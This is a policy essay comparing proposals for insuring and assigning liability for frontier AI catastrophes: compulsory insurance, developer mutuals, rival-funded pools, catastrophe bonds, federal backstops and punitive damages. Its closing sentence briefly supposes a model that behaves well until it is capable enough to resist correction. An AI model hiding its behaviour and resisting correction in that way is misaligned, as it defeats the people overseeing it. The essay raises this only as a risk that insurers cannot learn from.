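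One compromise would make the developer pay only if the criminal could not have done similar harm without the model. Victims would find this hard to prove, so the law could presume it for a short list of crimes, such as large cyberattacks, unless the developer shows otherwise. Another compromise would excuse developers that meet a government safety standard. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this would give companies less incentive to do more than the standard requires, which is a serious drawback while safety methods are still improving.

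Open-weight models make the choice harder. The developer can't cut off a criminal who has downloaded the weights, and the criminal may be able to remove the safeguards. Strict liability for misuse would therefore act mainly as a charge on publishing the weights. The charge should be small for a model that gives criminals little they don't already have, but it could reasonably be high enough to stop the release of one that lets amateurs carry out large cyberattacks.

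## Proposed mandates, mutuals and funds for frontier developers

Making the developer liable does not settle who pays when an accident costs more than the developer can afford. Trout has published the most detailed plans, which center on compulsory insurance. Other writers would collect the money from rival developers, bond investors or the federal government.

### Trout's two plans

In 2024 Trout proposed adapting nuclear liability law to Critical AI Occurrences. The developer would be strictly liable, victims could not sue anyone else, and the law would cap what the developer owed. Lawmakers could define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (a biological weapon, for example) or what the accident affects, such as a power grid. Near misses would also count, so a computer worm that shut down one hospital might qualify if only luck had kept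 it from shutting down hundreds.

Someone would have to decide which accidents qualify, and the threshold could be very high in practice, as it was in American nuclear law, under which even the Three Mile Island accident did not qualify.

Trout thinks raising the cap much beyond about $200bn would make developers do less without making them more careful. But no insurer could cover close to that much. In a plan published in December 2025, Trout proposes much less cover, about $2bn or more per developer, and treats the cap and exclusive liability as optional.

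The newer plan would apply only to the few companies at the frontier, and only to catastrophes named in the law. The insurance policy could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or systemic accidents involving large numbers of AI agents. The insurer would need a high credit rating, and a pure captive would not qualify.

Trout contrasts this with a mandate that covers many companies and many kinds of harm but requires only about $100m of cover. Several insurers would probably sell that cover, and some would underprice it to win customers. They would then wait to learn about the risk from claims, which works for small, frequent losses but not for a catastrophe. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, leaving smaller developers to find cover without them.

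The price estimates come from Trout's conversations with insurers. A few specialist insurers might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars for 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year, or $18m to $30m for a $300m policy. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. Trout expects the market to fail much past $500m because too few insurers would offer cover.

The plan requires more insurance than Trout thinks anyone would sell. The shortage is meant to push developers to form a mutual. If they didn't, the government could make insurance companies form a **joint underwriting association**, a pool in which insurers share a risk that none of them wants to take alone. Trout prefers the mutual. It would charge less because it returns any surplus to its members, and it would probably spend more on preventing accidents. Developers could lend it engineers, since they employ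 most of the people who understand the risk.

Insurance cover of $2bn would not give a developer enough financial incentive to adopt the $200m safety measure in the earlier example. At a fair price, the measure would reduce the premium by only $10m a year. Even if the insurer charged 10% of the limit and halved the premium for a developer that adopted the measure, the developer would save $100m, half of what the measure costs.

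The plan therefore depends mostly on the insurer's conditions for cover and on safety research that members fund together. This fits Trout's diagnosis, which puts less weight on bankruptcy than on developers' race for customers, their founders' overconfidence, and competitors' ability to copy safety research. A condition of cover could address all three, but only if the insurer knows what to require.

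### The frontier mutual and its backers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) argues for a mutual of frontier AI companies. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool safety research. The paper argues that courts are too slow for this job and notes that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

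OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a self-regulatory body modeled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Such a body could write the same safety rules as a mutual, but its members would not have to pay for each other's accidents.

All three proponents of the mutual have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops standards, audits and risk models for AI insurance. According to the biographies in Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Kvist is AIUC's chief executive and co-founder, and Dattani is another co-founder. Trout consulted for AIUC and then became a research fellow there. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, states that the underlying research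 predates that job and that AIUC didn't fund it. Still, AIUC could gain a lot of business from a law requiring AI insurance.

### Who else could pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, rival developers would have to cover the rest. The proposal is modeled on the state associations through which American insurers pay the policyholders of an insurer that has failed.

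Because rivals pay nothing until the responsible company has run out of money, that company has as much to lose as before, and its rivals gain a reason to watch it. The drawback is that the company has to fail first, and Friedman worries that its staff and technology might then pass to a less scrupulous owner. Friedman suggests that rivals could sometimes pay earlier, perhaps as a loan.

Each rival's share would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman would estimate from factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Those figures measure a developer's size much better than its carefulness. A company that doubled its safety staff would owe the same as before, just as an oil company that takes more care still owes the same levy to the tanker funds. Safety audit results would be a better basis for setting shares, if the auditors were reliable.

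In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose raising the money from investors through catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the entity pays out some or all of the money, and the investors lose that amount.

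Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year, and would want a return of 10% to 14% for taking such an unfamiliar risk. At those rates, a developer would pay the full value of its cover every seven to ten years. If five developers each spent $10m a year, they could together buy $350m to $500m of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3bn and $5bn within years.

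That sum is small for a catastrophe, but unlike a levy on rivals, it would already be in the account when the accident happened. The hard part is deciding when to release it. Waiting for a court judgment is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to a certain amount of resources, is quicker to confirm but may not match the harm victims suffer. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside after the measurable event and paying it out after the judgment.

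Reti and Weil would also adjust each developer's payments using an index of its safety practices, which someone would first have to build. They argue that if investors refused to buy the bonds, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers had assumed. A refusal could also mean that investors didn't trust the index or understand the trigger.

The AI pools modeled on P&I clubs would collect contributions from vendors and deployers in a single sector, such as health care or finance. This could work well for errors specific to that sector. But hospitals and banks often use the same few models, so one defect could drain several pools at once.

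*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers: compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry-run pool, and federal reinsurance for the most extreme events. The pool would absorb "recurring, non-catastrophic" losses. Those seem the wrong losses to share, because they are the easiest for an insurer to price for each company. Michigan's fuel tank owners became more careful after they moved from a shared fund to insurance priced for each owner.

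CSIS also favors three layers but would use the industry pool for large losses. Its figures come from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report with contributors from AIUC, large insurers and AI companies. Private insurance would pay about $500m, an industry-funded pool up to the low tens of billions, and the federal government would backstop both. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the government layer now but phase it in, because nobody could set it at a sensible level without data on AI losses.

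CSIS also wants the law to define in advance what kind of model failure would count, how large the losses must be and which official would certify the event. It cites the drug company Merck, whose insurers refused to pay about $1.4bn after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 because they considered it an act of war. Merck and the insurers settled only in January 2024.

| Proposal | Who pays first | Who pays next | Who bears the rest |
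|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | Mutual or joint underwriting association, $2bn or more | The developer | Victims |
| Friedman | The developer, until its money runs out | Rival developers | Victims, if rivals run out too |
| AI Frontiers | Bond investors, $350m to $500m at first | The developer | Victims |
| Stetler | The developer's insurer | Industry pool | Federal reinsurance |
| CSIS | The developer's insurer, about $500m | Industry pool, low tens of billions | Federal government |

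### A $1bn loss and a $50bn loss

Suppose a developer with $5bn in assets causes a catastrophe that harms strangers. The next table compares Trout's 2025 plan, with exactly $2bn of cover and no liability cap, to the layers in the CSIS paper. It assumes that the industry pool holds $20bn, that the developer owes nothing beyond the first two layers, as under Price-Anderson, and that the government pays the rest.

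| Who pays | $1bn loss, Trout | $1bn loss, CSIS | $50bn loss, Trout | $50bn loss, CSIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual or private insurer | $1bn | $0.5bn | $2bn | $0.5bn |
| Industry pool | – | $0.5bn | – | $20bn |
| The developer's own assets | $0 | $0 | $5bn | $0 |
| Federal government | – | $0 | – | $29.5bn |
| Victims | $0 | $0 | $43bn | $0 |

Both designs pay for the $1bn loss in full. Victims recover only 14% of the $50bn loss under Trout's plan, though a company as rich as Anthropic might be able to cover the full loss. Under the CSIS layers, victims recover everything, but taxpayers provide 59% of the money and the developer that caused the catastrophe keeps its $5bn.

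Lawmakers could fix the second problem by making the developer use up its own assets before the government pays anything. They could reduce the first by adding Friedman's rule to Trout's plan. Four rivals would then owe an average of $10.75bn each for the remaining $43bn. They might struggle to raise the money, because a catastrophe that large would probably scare investors away from the whole industry.

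### What cyber insurance achieved

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring software, and the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have used its record to argue that insurers won't do much for AI safety. Cyber insurers never became good at telling which clients had secure systems. CSIS similarly concludes that the market took about 20 years to mature, and that even then insurers had no reliable way to verify their clients' security controls.

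Trout replies partly by citing insurers' profits. In 2017 the *NotPetya* attack cost insurers about $3bn, but American cyber insurers still spent only 32.4% of their premiums on claims. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to criminals exploiting the sudden move to remote work during the pandemic. Premiums and losses have since returned to their earlier levels.

These figures show that cyber insurers can usually stay in business after a big attack, but not that anyone's computers became more secure, which is the claim Schwarcz and Wolff dispute. Insurers can also stay profitable by excluding the worst risks, as many cyber policies do. Trout acknowledges this, and accepts that market-wide profits are weak evidence of how well insurers price each client's risk.

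Trout's other replies are better. An insurer that can't measure a client's overall security can still refuse cover unless the client takes a particular precaution, as cyber insurers have done with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. An insurer can also charge more based on factors that are easy to observe, such as how many people use a model and in which industries. This would not make a developer train its model more carefully, but it might lead the developer to release it less widely.

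This helps more if many AI safety precautions are as simple as a login check, but much of AI safety is harder for an insurer to verify.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that regulators should require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form, because insurers won't collect the data on their own. This is one of the few points they and AIUC agree on. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

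Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI are exaggerated and that a market will develop without help, as one did for cyber risks. They may well be right about everyday business losses, but their argument is much less convincing for catastrophes, because the specialist AI policies offered so far pay at most $50m.

### Can an insurer act as a regulator?

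*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2022) makes a more general case against relying on insurers. Competition is a large part of the problem. If an insurer spends $10m working out how to make AI agents safer and tells its clients, a competitor that spent nothing can offer those safer clients a lower premium. The first insurer therefore has little reason to do the research.

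Trout proposes a single insurer, which would keep the benefit of its own research. Trout also notes that even Abraham and Schwarcz think specialist insurers can reduce losses effectively. Most of the well-known successes involve mutuals, though the evidence on shipowners' clubs suggests that even effective insurers may reduce losses only modestly.

Trout's plan for a monopoly insurer works much better under strict liability than under negligence. Courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so under negligence a single insurer could keep payouts low by keeping the whole industry's standards low. It would also have reason to avoid research that raised those standards. Under strict liability, the insurer would have to pay however careful the company had been, so it would gain from preventing accidents.

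Insurers might also lobby for laws that limit their clients' liability, or politicians might treat compulsory insurance as a substitute for regulation. Trout cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. Trout also argues that private rules can complement public ones, and that they tend to work better under the threat of government action. The nuclear industry's experience supports this, but the industry also had a regulator that could shut down a plant.

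### Pricing something that has never happened

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5bn. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover.

Trout argues from this and other cases that insurers do reasonably well with dangers they know about but can't measure precisely, and badly with those they haven't considered. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not expected long lockdowns and took heavy losses.

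*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the federal government require insurers to estimate their potential losses from the most severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. The exercise would be cheap and would show insurers where one event could trigger many of their policies.

It would tell them much less about how likely the event is. Setting a price requires both numbers, and for AI the likelihood may keep changing. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so a likelihood based on last year's models may already be out of date.

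### One failure, many claims

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers are right to fear correlated losses, in which one defect leads to many claims, because three companies' models account for over 80% of AI deployments. Their report advises insurers to exclude failures of these models from business policies for now.

Channeling claims to the developer would cap insurers' losses. In the earlier example of 10,000 insured businesses, one defect could cost their insurers $10bn. If all the claims went to the developer's $2bn policy instead, insurers would know they could lose no more than $2bn. But the victims would have to share that $2bn and seek the rest from the developer.

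A mutual of frontier developers might also have only five members, whereas the retrospective premium for American nuclear power is spread over 95 reactors. If each member paid 6% to 10% of a $2bn limit, the mutual would collect $600m to $1bn a year. It would need two to three years without claims or large expenses to save enough to pay one member's full limit. Until then it would need capital from its members, reinsurance or catastrophe bonds. Two large accidents in the same year could still ruin it.

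Members of a small mutual can watch each other more easily, as those of the early hull clubs did. But frontier developers would be fierce competitors and would not want each other's engineers to see their secrets. Expelling a careless member would also be hard if it cost the mutual a fifth of its income. Independent inspectors could protect the secrets, and a law making cover compulsory would give expulsion more force, since the expelled company would have to stop work or persuade the government to find it another insurer.

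### Is a mutual a cartel?

AI companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law so they can cooperate on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls this request a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law is enough when competitors agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities.

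A mutual could probably work with less coordination among its members, who need to share information about incidents and agree on conditions for cover, but not on prices or release dates. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would be legal under existing antitrust law, and would add an exemption only to remove doubt. American antitrust law also partly exempts the business of insurance where states regulate it, though this might not protect members that make agreements about their own products.

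The more serious risk is to newcomers. If the law requires developers to have insurance and the only insurer is a mutual owned by established developers, those developers could keep a new company out by refusing to cover it or by setting conditions that only large companies can meet. The law could require the mutual to accept any developer that meets published standards, and let rejected applicants appeal to a regulator. A joint underwriting association would largely avoid the problem because insurance companies, not developers, would run it.

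### Does a cap subsidize developers?

A cap on liability can act as a subsidy, as critics of nuclear law argue. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a cap set well above its assets does not reduce what victims could collect. That is correct for a company with $5bn in assets and a cap of $200bn. But if lawmakers also capped liability at the $2bn of cover in the later plan, a company with $131bn would escape nearly all the liability it could have paid.

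The government backstop in the CSIS paper raises the same concern. It might encourage developers to take larger risks even if it never pays out. CSIS argues that it would never pay out, and so would cost nothing, if AI turns out to be easy to insure. Trout and colleagues warn that the government's terrorism insurance program works in practice as a subsidy and may have made its beneficiaries less careful. Charging developers a yearly fee for the backstop would help, particularly if riskier developers paid more.

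### Losses too large for any fund

Some losses are too large for any of these plans. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16tn, and notes that someone could use AI to spread a worse virus. If AI caused human extinction, there would be nobody left to compensate.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposed making developers pay in advance for the risk of catastrophes too large to compensate. When a developer causes a smaller accident, the court would add punitive damages if the same conduct had also risked such a catastrophe. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop.

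Suppose a system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100m accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10tn catastrophe. The catastrophe adds $100m a year to expected harm, but no court could collect $10tn afterwards. A court could instead award punitive damages for that risk when the smaller accident happens. Since that happens once in 100 years on average, the punitive damages would have to be 100 times $100m, or $10bn. Including compensation for the accident itself, the developer would then expect to pay $101m a year, which equals the total expected harm.

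The calculation depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the true chance of the catastrophe is one in a million, the right award is $1bn. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in this example they are 100 times the compensation. Some states forbid insurers from paying punitive damages, so compulsory insurance might not cover them. The developer also never pays these damages if the catastrophe happens first.

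Trout suggests that the government could act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums for catastrophes that no company would insure. For extinction, the premium would effectively be a tax, which the government could spend on safety. The tax would not depend on a smaller accident happening first, but someone would still have to estimate the probability of extinction. Trout mentions prediction markets as a possible source of estimates, though nobody could collect on a bet that extinction would happen.

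Trout also expects precautions against insurable catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction where the two risks are correlated. That seems plausible for security precautions, since thieves could use a stolen model for an ordinary cyberattack or something far worse. It is less plausible for a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to resist correction, because the insurer would have no smaller accidents to learn from.
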